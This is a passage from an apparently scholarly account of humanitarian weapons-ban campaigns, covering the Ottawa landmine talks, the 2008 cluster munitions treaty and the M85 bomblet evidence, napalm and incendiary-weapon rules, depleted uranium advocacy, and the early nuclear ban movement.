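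### What the United States asked for

The United States had at first looked like a leader on the issue. In 1994 President Clinton became the first head of government to raise the need for a ban at the UN. But his administration stayed out of the Ottawa process until 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final talks, when it announced that it would take part and seek changes (Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reported the announcement). Rutherford lists five demands, which the Americans presented as a single package:

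- An exception for mines in Korea, where 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of about a million.
- A delay before the treaty took effect. The Americans proposed nine years, and The Spokesman-Review calculated that, added to a ten-year phase-out already in the text, this could postpone full compliance for up to nineteen.
- A change to the definition of an anti-personnel mine, so that American packs containing both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines would remain legal.
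- Stricter verification.
- A right to withdraw from the treaty in a national emergency.

The change to the definition shows how much a few words could matter. The draft allowed anti-tank mines to have "anti-handling devices", which explode if someone tampers with the mine. The Americans wanted the term to cover devices "near" the mine as well as those attached to it. Their anti-personnel mines, scattered around the anti-tank mines, would then have counted as anti-handling devices. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The drafters refused, and also left out the word "primarily", which had weakened the CCW protocol.

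The American delegation dropped the Korean exception and asked for a long deferral that would have had much the same effect. On 16 September it asked for a day's delay to look for support (RFE/RL, 1997). The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except the deferral. Australia, Germany, Spain and Japan were willing to accept some of the requests. But African states, which made up about a third of the participants and many of which had mines in their own soil, were united against any exceptions. With Africa opposed, the Americans could not reach a two-thirds majority, and they withdrew.

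Opponents of the exceptions were also concerned about stigma. If the treaty allowed mines for countries with serious enough security problems, every government that wanted mines would claim to have such problems. Leahy argued that a treaty based on stigmatising a weapon could not set "different standards for different nations". Delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much, since Russia and China would stay out anyway. Leahy also blamed his own government, which he said had gone to Oslo with "demands that had no chance of being accepted", according to the Acronym Institute.

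Clinton said that he could not "in good conscience" sign the treaty (Clinton 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He argued that the Korean mines lay in a strip of land where no civilians lived, and that American anti-tank packs switched themselves off after a battle. He also objected that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems while banning American ones. This was his best argument, because the campaign worried about anti-handling devices too. But an anti-handling device threatens people who disturb the mine it is attached to, while the American packs also threatened anyone who walked past.

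### Were mines simply dispensable?

Sceptics argue that governments signed the treaty simply because they could do without landmines. The pattern of signatures partly supports this. By March 1999, 71 per cent of states in the Middle East and North Africa and 60 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region had not signed, compared with 6 per cent in the Americas, where few governments feared invasion. Rutherford rejects this explanation but concedes that most signatories "give up nothing they need to defend themselves".

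Studies of military value also seem to support it. In March 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, which examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which these mines had decided the outcome. Serving and retired officers from nine countries endorsed its conclusion that the humanitarian damage far outweighed the military value. But the Red Cross already wanted a ban by then, and most weapons would fail the test of deciding a war. American military studies of a narrower question found that anti-personnel mines significantly slowed enemy troops trying to clear a path through anti-tank mines, which could be true even if the mines never decided a war.

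As with lasers, however, low military value cannot explain the timing. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW agreed only to restrict mines, and thirteen months later 97 governments promised a ban. Eight of the twelve biggest mine producers and exporters of the previous thirty years, including Italy, France and Britain, signed the treaty and stopped production.

Public opinion does not explain the pattern of signatures well either. In a 1996 Gallup poll of 21 countries, 83 per cent of Russians and 82 per cent of Indians wanted their country to join a ban, but neither government signed. Japan had the lowest support, at 58 per cent, and signed. Military need better explains why Russia and India stayed out, but Clinton's decisions suggest that this need depended partly on the time and money available to develop alternatives. On the day he rejected the treaty, he ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives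 that would let it stop using anti-personnel mines by 2003 everywhere except Korea, and to have replacements ready for Korea by 2006.

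## Cluster munitions: the campaign that led to the 2008 treaty

The landmine treaty did not cover cluster munitions, although their unexploded bomblets injure people in much the same way as landmines. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and releases dozens or hundreds of these small explosives, also known as submunitions. Armies valued cluster munitions because a single launch could hit targets spread over a wide area, such as a column of vehicles. In May 2008, 107 governments agreed in Dublin to ban cluster munitions, and 94 governments signed the treaty in Oslo that December.

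### Two kinds of harm

During an attack, the bomblets land on whatever is below them. The American M26 rocket carries 644 bomblets, according to Human Rights Watch, and a typical volley of six rockets scatters 3,864 of them over an area with a radius of one kilometre. Soldiers who fire a volley at a gun position beside a village can't be sure of missing the village.

More harm comes later, because some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground until someone disturbs them. In tests, between 5 and 23 per cent of the M26's bomblets failed, so one volley could leave about 190 to 890 duds. Defenders of the weapon often replied that all munitions leave duds. The campaigner Østern pointed out in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* that, at the same 5 per cent failure rate, 500 ordinary bombs would leave 25 duds, while 500 cluster bombs with 202 bomblets each would leave 5,050.

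Campaigners often said that these duds were in effect landmines. This was another case of grafting, this time onto the 1997 landmine ban, and it helped that many people in the charities had worked on that ban. The comparison did not hold legally, because a bomblet is designed to explode on landing, not when a person sets it off. It also left out the people hit during the attack. And because it focused on the duds, a manufacturer could respond by offering to build a bomblet that always exploded.

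### From Geneva to Oslo

Charities formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, but parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had still agreed no specific rules on the weapon when Israel fired huge numbers of bomblets into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. That November, at a CCW review conference in Geneva, 25 governments called for a ban on cluster munitions that posed "serious humanitarian hazards". *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) is the fullest account of what happened next. Borrie was a UN researcher who attended most of the talks and sympathised with the ban, and Norway paid for his book.

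Britain drafted a much weaker proposal with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided for one more meeting of experts to discuss how existing law applied, and the conference accepted it. On the second-to-last day, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold its own conference to start work on a treaty. The head of the British delegation complained of having "the rug pulled from beneath us".

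Britain went to Oslo anyway. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, wrote to Støre that her government did not want to create a "parallel track" to the CCW, and underlined the words by hand. Norway was proposing exactly that. Støre wanted the British there because their presence would make it harder to portray the initiative as hostile to NATO. Norway does not seem to have formally invited the United States.

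Forty-nine governments came to the conference in February 2007. All but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed its declaration, which committed them to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final negotiations in Dublin. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru steered this Oslo process and prepared the drafts. Like the Ottawa process on landmines, it gave no single government a veto.

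Survivors also had a larger role in the new forum. At the CCW, the few who attended sat at the back with the charities and sometimes got to speak at the end of a session. In Oslo, a Serbian army deminer called Branislav Kapetanović addressed campaigners and officials the day before the conference opened. He had lost his hands and feet in 2000 while clearing American bomblets. Handicap International helped survivors take part in the later meetings too, and had to reassure some colleagues that it was not exploiting the survivors.

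### The uses of a vague phrase

Forty-six governments signed up because they could interpret "unacceptable harm" differently. A government with modern bomblets could take the phrase to mean only other countries' old ones, while campaigners could apply it to all cluster munitions because they believed every one harmed civilians unacceptably. Norway's letter of invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. The draft declaration left out "those", which worried Britain and other European governments because the phrase could now describe the whole category. Germany wanted to settle the definition at once, but the chairs postponed it.

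Campaigners were having the same argument among themselves. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to oppose "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, because they thought more governments would listen. Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, and Richard Moyes of Landmine Action feared that this wording would divide the weapon into good and bad types and lead the talks into the technical disputes that had occupied the CCW for years. They compromised after the Oslo conference. The coalition called for a treaty "banning cluster munitions" and added that these were unreliable and inaccurate weapons, so the adjectives gave the reason for the ban instead of limiting which weapons it would cover.

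At the Vienna conference in December 2007, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that accurate and reliable cluster munitions should stay legal. They cited the Red Cross, which had criticised "inaccurate and unreliable" ones. The Red Cross delegation had to explain that it had been describing what was wrong with nearly all existing cluster munitions, not proposing a test for which ones to keep.

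Governments also chose their words carefully. Britain called the cluster munitions it was prepared to give up "dumb". Others described bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism as "smart", the same word that had helped exempt some landmines from restrictions in 1996.

### Who had to prove what

The draft for the Lima conference banned "prohibited cluster munitions", which it then defined. Britain and its allies took this to mean that the treaty would cover only some types. The draft for Vienna dropped "unacceptable harm" from its main article and banned cluster munitions, which it defined as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. The definition continued "It does not mean the following", above three blank entries that delegates called the "dot, dot, dots".

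Nash had lobbied for this approach, telling the organisers that governments would need better evidence to justify an exception. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, gave Borrie the more practical reason that it was easier to organise the discussion around "what's out and what's in".

Whatever the motive, the Vienna draft changed the effect of deadlock. In the CCW, deadlock had meant no new rules, but under the draft, if a government failed to win support for an exception, its weapon would be banned.

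About fifteen governments, most of them American allies, worked together against this and became known as the "like-minded". They were badly outnumbered at the Vienna conference, where officials from 138 states had registered, many from developing countries that saw no reason to exempt anything. The like-minded complained that states without cluster munitions had no real stake in the negotiation, although some of those states had bomblets lying in their fields.

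### The M85

The like-minded had one strong candidate for an exception, the Israeli-made M85 bomblet. It has a second, delayed fuze that should destroy it if it does not explode on landing. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and bomblets, manufacturers' tests showing failure rates as low as 1 per cent had persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy such weapons. Several governments therefore proposed to ban only bomblets that lacked a self-destruct mechanism or failed more than 1 per cent of the time.

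In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in Lebanon that Israel had hit with M85 bomblets in 2006, to check how many had failed to explode. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid. Three sites had data good enough for firm estimates, with failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. They concluded that about one bomblet in ten had failed, not counting cases in which a whole shell did not open properly.

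They also explained why the tests had been so misleading. Testers fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the main fuze usually works, so the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. In combat, gunners firing at longer ranges use larger charges, which make the shell spin faster and can damage the bomblets as they come out. Others collide in the air or get hit by fragments from nearby bomblets. If a bomblet is damaged in one of these ways before it has armed, neither fuze can set it off.

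Manufacturers also cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which excluded duds that had not armed. King and colleagues objected that rough handling can arm such a dud and then set it off.

Norway's foreign ministry paid for this research and Østern was a co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, so it was not disinterested. Its sample of three sites was also small. But campaigners were not the only people who found that the M85 failed too often. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance work in southern Lebanon, told Inter Press Service that its failure rate was 6 per cent or more, which is well below 10 per cent but far too high for a 1 per cent rule. The M85's defenders were right that it was an improvement, because it failed less often than American models without self-destruct. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to the self-destruct mechanism.

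Borrie thinks that the report presented in Vienna won the argument about the burden of proof, though Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland still defended such bomblets in Wellington two months later. Its most damaging point was perhaps that nobody could enforce a failure rate. The United States had already relaxed such a standard. In 2001 the Pentagon ordered that new submunitions fail less than 1 per cent of the time, but it later allowed up to 4 per cent at some ranges for a rocket that could not meet the limit.

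Norwegian People's Aid calculated in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) that even if the cluster munitions used in Lebanon had met a 1 per cent failure rate, they would still have left roughly 40,000 duds. The notice accompanied a new edition of the report after Lithuania left the treaty.

### What Article 2 bans

The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed a text in Dublin that keeps the structure of the Vienna draft and fills its blanks with three exceptions. The text defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff, those designed exclusively for air defence, and those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects.

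The like-minded cared most about the third exception. A weapon qualifies only if it meets all five conditions below. The table compares them with the M85, using figures from Human Rights Watch for the number of bomblets in a shell and from King and colleagues for the typical weight of this type of bomblet.

| Condition | The M85 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions in each munition | 49 or 63 in each shell |
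| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms | About 300 grams |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target | Explodes wherever it lands |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Mechanical |
| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | None |

The conditions address both of the weapon's harms. A munition with a few submunitions that target individual vehicles will not cover a square kilometre. Large submunitions are also harder to overlook and less tempting for a child to pick up. If a submunition misses, the first of the two electronic devices should blow it up. If that fails, the second makes it inoperable once a component such as the battery has run down.

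A self-destruct mechanism is therefore only one of five conditions, though some governments had hoped it would be enough to exempt a weapon. The exception was still valuable because it suits sensor-fuzed weapons, which carry a few large submunitions that search for tanks. Germany had already said it wanted to replace its older cluster munitions with these weapons.

The definition contains no failure rate, and "unacceptable harm" now appears only in the preamble. Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions, but they could measure a failure rate properly only after a war. Using number and weight also makes the ban harder to evade than the one on blinding lasers, because a manufacturer can describe a laser as a dazzler but can't pass off a weapon with 49 bomblets as one with nine. The exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody has shown that a shell with ten submunitions is much worse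 than a shell with nine.

### Britain changes its mind

Britain had more to lose from a ban than most of the governments involved. It had used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, and it wanted to keep the M85 and a rocket fired from helicopters. But on 28 May 2008, two days before the Dublin conference ended, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would support a ban that covered all its cluster munitions.

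In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), the political scientist Margarita Petrova explains the change. A government is rhetorically entrapped when it has publicly defended its conduct by some standard and then has trouble abandoning that standard. Britain had defended the M85 as a bomblet that rarely left duds, and so had accepted that duds were what mattered. Once the evidence from Lebanon came out, Britain had to either give up the weapon or find a new reason to keep it. A government is enticed when it also has something to gain by changing its position, such as credit for helping to secure a strong treaty.

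Entrapment fits the record well but does not fully explain the timing, since Britain kept defending the M85 for months after the report appeared. Divisions within the government probably mattered too. As early as the Oslo conference, the development minister, Hilary Benn, was pressing the foreign and defence ministries to join the declaration. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that charities moved decisions about the use of force from commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate. That may be why the prime minister ended up deciding whether Britain would keep an artillery shell.

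Other governments also gave up self-destructing bomblets. France, which had coordinated the like-minded states, withdrew its model from service when it signed the treaty. Japan had refused to endorse the Oslo declaration and seemed as attached to its stocks as Finland, which did not sign the treaty. Borrie attributes Japan's decision to stay in the talks largely to pressure from the Japanese press, and Japan eventually signed.

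### Praise as well as shame

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, compares landmines with cluster munitions and argues that states' ambition to lead and campaigners' praise, rather than imitation and shaming, drive the early part of a norm cascade. She also argues that a cascade can start sooner than Finnemore and Sikkink's theory predicts, and that a norm may take off *because* the great powers oppose it, not just despite their opposition.

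This describes the governments that ran the Oslo process well. Nobody had shamed Norway into starting it. The governing parties had agreed in 2005 to take international action on cluster munitions, and both Norway and Austria suspended use of their own M85s during the talks. American hostility also left the leading role open to smaller countries. Norway would have had a much smaller role if the United States had proposed its own treaty.

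It is harder to say how much the praise achieved. A government that already wants to lead will attract praise, so praise and leadership would go together even if praise had no effect. Praise also seems to influence a government less when it has weapons to give up. Britain, for example, faced years of criticism before it received any credit.

### Fighting alongside countries that had not signed

The United States stayed away from the conferences but lobbied its allies throughout. Its main concern was a clause forbidding members to "assist" anyone in an activity the treaty banned. NATO armies plan operations together, share bases and call in one another's artillery, so the United States feared that an allied officer might be prosecuted for taking part in an operation in which American forces used cluster munitions. In late 2007 American embassies circulated a paper titled "Potential Effects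 of Criminalizing NATO Interoperability" in NATO capitals.

The delegates settled on Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty, even if those countries might use cluster munitions. Members themselves still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munition. The landmine treaty has no equivalent clause.

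The obvious objection is that this weakens the ban where allies are most likely to need it. A British officer could ask for American fire support knowing that the Americans might use cluster munitions, so long as the choice of weapon was not his. The article also says a member may not "itself" stockpile cluster munitions, which leaves room for dispute over whether it may let an ally store them on its territory. But without a clause like this, several NATO governments might not have signed.

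Article 21 also requires members to urge other countries to join, to tell them about members' obligations under the treaty, and to make their "best efforts to discourage" them from using cluster munitions. In effect, members that fight alongside the United States took on a legal duty to help stigmatise one of its weapons.

### Would a weaker treaty have done more?

The best argument against the Oslo process was that Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all stayed away. Charities estimated that the United States alone held between 700 million and a billion submunitions. All seven countries belonged to the CCW, so even a modest CCW protocol might have protected more civilians than a total ban among governments with far smaller stocks. When Norway announced its conference, the American delegate, Ronald Bettauer, said that going outside the CCW was "not healthy"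 for it. The Americans also argued that cluster munitions often caused less damage to civilians than the larger bombs armies would use instead.

Supporters of the ban replied that no such protocol was on offer. The CCW had refused to negotiate in November 2006, only months after the war in Lebanon. It agreed to "negotiate a proposal" a year later, when the Oslo process was well under way, but Russia still doubted that talks had any practical basis. China opposed technical improvements to the weapon, which were almost all the United States wanted. Members negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 and failed to agree.

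The reply is convincing for 2006 but less so for later years. The Oslo process seems to have made the Americans more willing to negotiate, as its supporters said, but it also gave the countries that had joined the ban a reason to reject anything weaker. CCW members kept trying until November 2011, when they considered a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it, but about fifty governments, many already committed to the 2008 treaty, said it would make newer bomblets respectable again, and the draft failed for lack of consensus.

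## Napalm and depleted uranium: strong images without a ban

No treaty bans napalm or depleted uranium, although napalm's name was one of the most notorious in modern warfare and depleted uranium's name brings nuclear bombs to mind. Governments did ban cluster munitions, even though the term meant little to most people.

### How napalm became notorious

Napalm is petrol thickened into a gel that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning. The burns can destroy both layers of the skin and the nerves and muscle beneath. In *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, Rosert (2018) traced the weapon's reputation through the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1945 to 1980. During the Korean War, both papers mentioned napalm constantly because it appeared in the UN's daily communiqués, and for a long time hardly anyone objected. Then an article described in detail a person burned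 by napalm. Readers wrote outraged letters, and churches condemned the weapon.

Interest faded when the war ended and revived when the United States went to war in Vietnam. The first anti-war demonstration that the papers linked to napalm took place in April 1965, and protesters later used napalm to burn draft files. From 1967 to 1970 the papers wrote more about protests against napalm than about its use in the war.

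Nick Ut photographed nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running from a napalm attack in June 1972. The big protests were already over by then, and efforts to restrict incendiary weapons had begun years earlier. The Red Cross had proposed prohibiting them in 1956, and the UN Secretary-General had called for limits on napalm in 1970. The picture briefly renewed attention to the issue. Later in 1972 the General Assembly described incendiary weapons as "a category of arms viewed with horror", according to UNODA's *Incendiary Weapons*.

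### Why napalm and not cluster munitions?

American forces also used cluster munitions heavily in Vietnam, and these caused wounds as terrible as napalm's. When diplomats began discussing inhumane weapons in 1974, seven governments led by Sweden wanted to ban both weapons. The CCW restricted napalm in 1980 but not cluster munitions. Both proposals went through the same meetings, so the forum cannot explain why only napalm was restricted.

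Rosert's explanation is that napalm received more attention than cluster munitions. The two newspapers gave it about seven times as much attention. They reported fourteen times as many protests and other public actions against napalm, and eight times as many statements blaming someone for using or making it. In General Assembly debates, napalm received more than twenty times as much attention as cluster munitions.

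Rosert gives two main reasons for the gap between napalm and cluster munitions. First, everyone knows what fire does to skin, whereas critics of cluster munitions called them destructive and indiscriminate but seldom explained how they injured people. Almost nobody in her sources associated them with fear. Second, the Korean War had already made napalm familiar, so critics of the Vietnam War did not have to introduce it. The names may also have mattered, although Rosert does not test this separately. Diplomats discussed cluster munitions as "anti-personnel fragmentation weapons", a term that would have made a poor slogan.

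This attention influenced the people who set the agenda. Successive UN Secretaries-General promoted action on napalm and ignored cluster munitions, although the Red Cross took up both. The proposal on cluster munitions met resistance at Lugano in 1976, and most of its sponsors dropped it. Only Mexico was still pressing for it when the CCW talks began.

This account has two difficulties. About half of napalm's coverage during the Vietnam years was about protests, so the mobilisation partly produced the attention that is meant to explain it. Rosert replies that in both cases attention came before the protests, in Korea by almost two years. She also treats the weapons as similar in military value because armies used both on a large scale. Large-scale use shows that both were useful, but not that they were equally useful, and governments may have resisted the cluster munitions proposal harder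 because they would have lost a more useful weapon.

By the final talks the public had largely lost interest, but delegates still felt that people expected a result on napalm. One compared an agreement without a rule on incendiary weapons to "a fire-brigade which had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe". The United States was reluctant, and the Soviet Union would agree only if the Americans did. Both conceded in the last days of the talks.

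### What Protocol III permits

The CCW's Protocol III limits how armies may use incendiary weapons. It does not stop anyone from making, stockpiling or selling them.

| Target | Dropped from aircraft | Fired from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Military target within a concentration of civilians | Prohibited | Permitted if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions |
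| Forests and other plants | Permitted only if they hide soldiers or military targets, or are themselves military targets | Same rule |
| Soldiers away from civilians | Permitted | Permitted |

The last row is surprising because napalm horrified people by what it did to the human body, and it burns soldiers and civilians alike. The protocol is based almost entirely on the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants, and adds nothing to the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

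Campaigners have concentrated on two other gaps. The first is the different treatment of air and ground attacks, which Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons* calls arbitrary because a shell burns people much as a bomb does. The second is the definition in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* (1980), which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. White phosphorus also causes severe burns, but armies say they use it to make smoke or light up a battlefield, so it falls outside the protocol (Ibbotson and Shang, 2025). The word "primarily" also weakened the CCW's landmine rules in 1996. Napalm's bad name helped little here, because white phosphorus has a different name and a different official purpose.

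Attempts to close these gaps have achieved very little. Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Humanitarian Protections* (2011), written with a Harvard law clinic, asked CCW members to agree in November 2011 to review the protocol, and to adopt amendments by the end of 2012. They adopted none, and a decade later Russia and Cuba were blocking even informal consultations. In June 2022 the UN's disarmament office held an online discussion of incendiary weapons, by coincidence on the fiftieth anniversary of Ut's photograph. About seventy people attended, according to Moyes's *Challenging incendiary weapons* (2022).

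Rosert still counts napalm as a success because a norm emerged. She describes the law as weak but the stigma as strong, "despite occasional breaches". If she is right, napalm's reputation has restrained armies more than the protocol has.

The public had ignored cluster munitions, yet they were later banned completely and napalm never was. This may be because no government has started negotiations on incendiary weapons outside the CCW, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Another possible reason is that a weak rule lets governments say they have already dealt with the problem, but this is less convincing because the CCW also had a weak rule on landmines from 1980, and that did not stop the Ottawa process.

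### Depleted uranium

Campaigners against depleted uranium have not got as far as treaty negotiations. The metal is left over when uranium is enriched for reactors or bombs. It is about two-thirds denser than lead, and armies use solid rods of it to pierce tank armour. The rods catch fire on impact and leave a fine dust that people can inhale. UNIDIR's *Uranium Weapons* (2008), a collection of articles, reports that American forces used 286 tonnes in the 1991 Gulf War, 11 in the Balkans and 75 in the Iraq war that began in 2003.

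The name "depleted uranium" is both alarming and reassuring, since "uranium" suggests a nuclear weapon and "depleted" suggests that the danger has gone. Ian Fairlie, a radiation consultant who wrote for the collection, estimates that the metal is about 75 per cent as radioactive as natural uranium and thinks "slightly less radioactive" would describe it better. The main campaign left out "depleted" and called itself the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW).

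Norway paid for some of this coalition's research. Belgium banned uranium weapons in 2007 and Costa Rica in 2011, according to Statewatch (2012), though neither country is known to have owned any. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2007, asking governments for their views. ICIP's *Uranium weapons* reports that in a later UN vote, 148 states supported more openness about where armies had used the weapons. None of the UN resolutions was binding.

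### Why the leading organisations stayed away

Neither the Red Cross nor Human Rights Watch had made depleted uranium a priority. Writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in October 2014, Carpenter said she thought this was partly because it was a health, environmental and arms control problem. In her research, causes that span several fields have the most trouble getting adopted in any of them. The uranium campaigners also had closer ties to the anti-nuclear and environmental movements than to the people who had worked on landmines.

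Carpenter added that leading organisations look for issues where they can combine personal testimony with statistics and show clearly what caused the harm. An *E-International Relations* review of her book lists similar requirements, including an obviously vulnerable victim and an obviously guilty perpetrator. A child with leukaemia in southern Iraq is as vulnerable as a child who steps on a mine, but no doctor can say that a particular shell caused the illness.

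The campaigners tried to solve this by reframing their cause as one of "toxic remnants of war", which tied it to existing rules about unexploded munitions. ICBUW's *Precaution in Practice* (2012) was part of an effort to apply the precautionary principle, which would require armies to show that the weapons were safe before using them. Carpenter thought in 2014 that the new approach might be working. But the humanitarian disarmament website that published Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, lists ten issues, which include "Conflict and the Environment" but not depleted uranium. The broader framing may therefore have reached the agenda without the demand for a ban.

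*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that the agenda depends less on the big organisations than Carpenter claims, and more on a small group of professionals who move between organisations and prefer causes that suit their expertise. That would also have put the uranium campaigners at a disadvantage, because they came from outside this group. But depleted uranium was only relatively neglected, since the paper includes it among the "high-profile" campaigns since 1992.

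### Was the evidence good enough?

The rival explanation is that the leading organisations stayed away from the issue because nobody had shown that the weapons did much harm. Fahey (2004), in *The Emergence and Decline of the Debate over Depleted Uranium Munitions*, makes a version of this case. He had helped American veterans claim compensation and was not sympathetic to the Pentagon. He writes that activists were effective in the 1990s because they relied on the government's own documents. Officials had told investigators for years that only a few dozen veterans had been exposed, then admitted in 1998 that poor warnings might have caused "thousands of unnecessary exposures".

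Fahey writes that the campaign lost its credibility after the Kosovo war of 1999. Some activists and the Yugoslav government called the weapons genocidal, and Saddam Hussein blamed them for cancers and birth defects in Iraq. Activists who questioned such claims faced personal attacks. The Pentagon had made the exaggeration easier by boasting about how many tanks the weapons had destroyed, which made the battlefields seem more contaminated than they probably were. Fahey estimates that uranium rounds hit only about one in seven of the Iraqi tanks destroyed in 1991.

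The scientific evidence was mixed. Britain's Royal Society judged the risks to soldiers very low. Fairlie thought that later studies of cells and animals gave more reason for concern, but he still found it hard to attribute more than a minor role in Gulf War veterans' illnesses to uranium. *Hazard Aware*, a report by the Dutch group PAX, which campaigns on the issue, acknowledges that most official studies rate the risk as generally low. Few researchers had studied how much dust civilians were exposed to, so these studies did not settle how great the risk was.

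This uncertainty also weakened the legal case. In Stanford CIS's *Iraq War records reignite debate over US use of depleted uranium*, Stanford professor Beth Van Schaack called the weapons' legality "indeterminate" and said the law was hard to apply without better health data. Existing treaties did not help because, as the lawyer Avril McDonald explains in the UNIDIR collection, they generally define a weapon by what its makers designed it to do, and these rods are designed to pierce armour. Protocol III explicitly exempts armour-piercing rounds that also start fires. McDonald still favoured a ban as a precaution, but a chemist who commented on Carpenter's post pointed out that all explosive weapons leave toxic residues, so the same argument would rule out all of them.

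The two explanations overlap, since Carpenter herself says that weak evidence deters leading organisations. But weak evidence cannot fully explain their reluctance, because some of them later took up autonomous weapons, which had no known victims. Perhaps predictions were easier to defend than claims about existing harm, which official studies could contradict. The organisations' reluctance may also have helped keep the evidence weak, because groups with money and access to war zones could have pressed for the missing studies.

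### How much can two cases show?

A notorious name and a famous photograph do not guarantee a ban, as the napalm case shows. The napalm and depleted uranium cases both fit the view that a campaign also needs gatekeepers, accepted evidence and a suitable forum, but they cannot show that each of these is necessary. The two campaigns lacked different things. Nobody doubted that napalm burned people, and the Red Cross wanted rules, but a ban needed the agreement of both superpowers during the Cold War. The uranium campaign lacked the support of the leading organisations and agreed evidence of harm, and it faced armies that valued the weapon. Blinding lasers were banned in a forum that required consensus, so that requirement does not always prevent a ban.

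Cluster munitions offer a better comparison because their injuries were much the same in the 1970s, when a ban failed, as in 2008, when one succeeded. By 2008 campaigners had field evidence from Lebanon, the support of leading organisations and a forum where no state had a veto. The Cold War had also ended. With so many changes, even this comparison cannot show which mattered most.

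## Nuclear weapons: a ban treaty without the nuclear powers

The campaign against nuclear weapons had much of what helped win the ban on cluster munitions: strong evidence of harm, the support of the Red Cross and a forum where no state had a veto. In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part in the talks, and none has joined the treaty since.

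Those nine are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The usual justification for the weapons is deterrence, the idea that nobody will attack a country that can destroy the attacker in return. About thirty other countries, mostly in NATO, rely on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary, which diplomats call the "nuclear umbrella".

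### From deterrence to detonation

Governments had long discussed nuclear weapons in terms of warhead numbers, missile ranges and strategic stability, which left countries without the weapons little to contribute. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five states keep their weapons for the time being in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. By the 2000s, many of the other members had lost patience.

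Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had long described what the bombs did to people. *Japanese Non-State Actors' Under-Recognised Contributions to the International Anti-Nuclear Weapons Movement* (2022) credits them with keeping attention on this for decades, and credits Japanese groups with helping to bring the question of the weapons' legality before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s. The court advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, which is the situation for which governments say they keep the weapons.

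In April 2010 the president of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, urged diplomats to consider the suffering nuclear weapons cause. A month later the NPT's members, including its five nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern" at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of them. Norway, Mexico and Austria, which had all helped to run the Oslo process on cluster munitions, then held conferences on those consequences.

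| Conference | States taking part | Nuclear-armed states present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | India, Pakistan | The chair concluded that nobody could give adequate help after a detonation |
| Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014 | 146 | India, Pakistan | The chair called for a legally binding instrument |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | Britain, India, Pakistan, United States | Austria issued a pledge to fill a "legal gap" |

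At Oslo, relief agencies explained that they could do little after even one nuclear explosion over a city, because it would kill many of the doctors and wreck the hospitals. Later meetings spent more time on the risk of an accident or false alarm. The five NPT nuclear powers boycotted Oslo, saying it would distract from practical steps towards disarmament.

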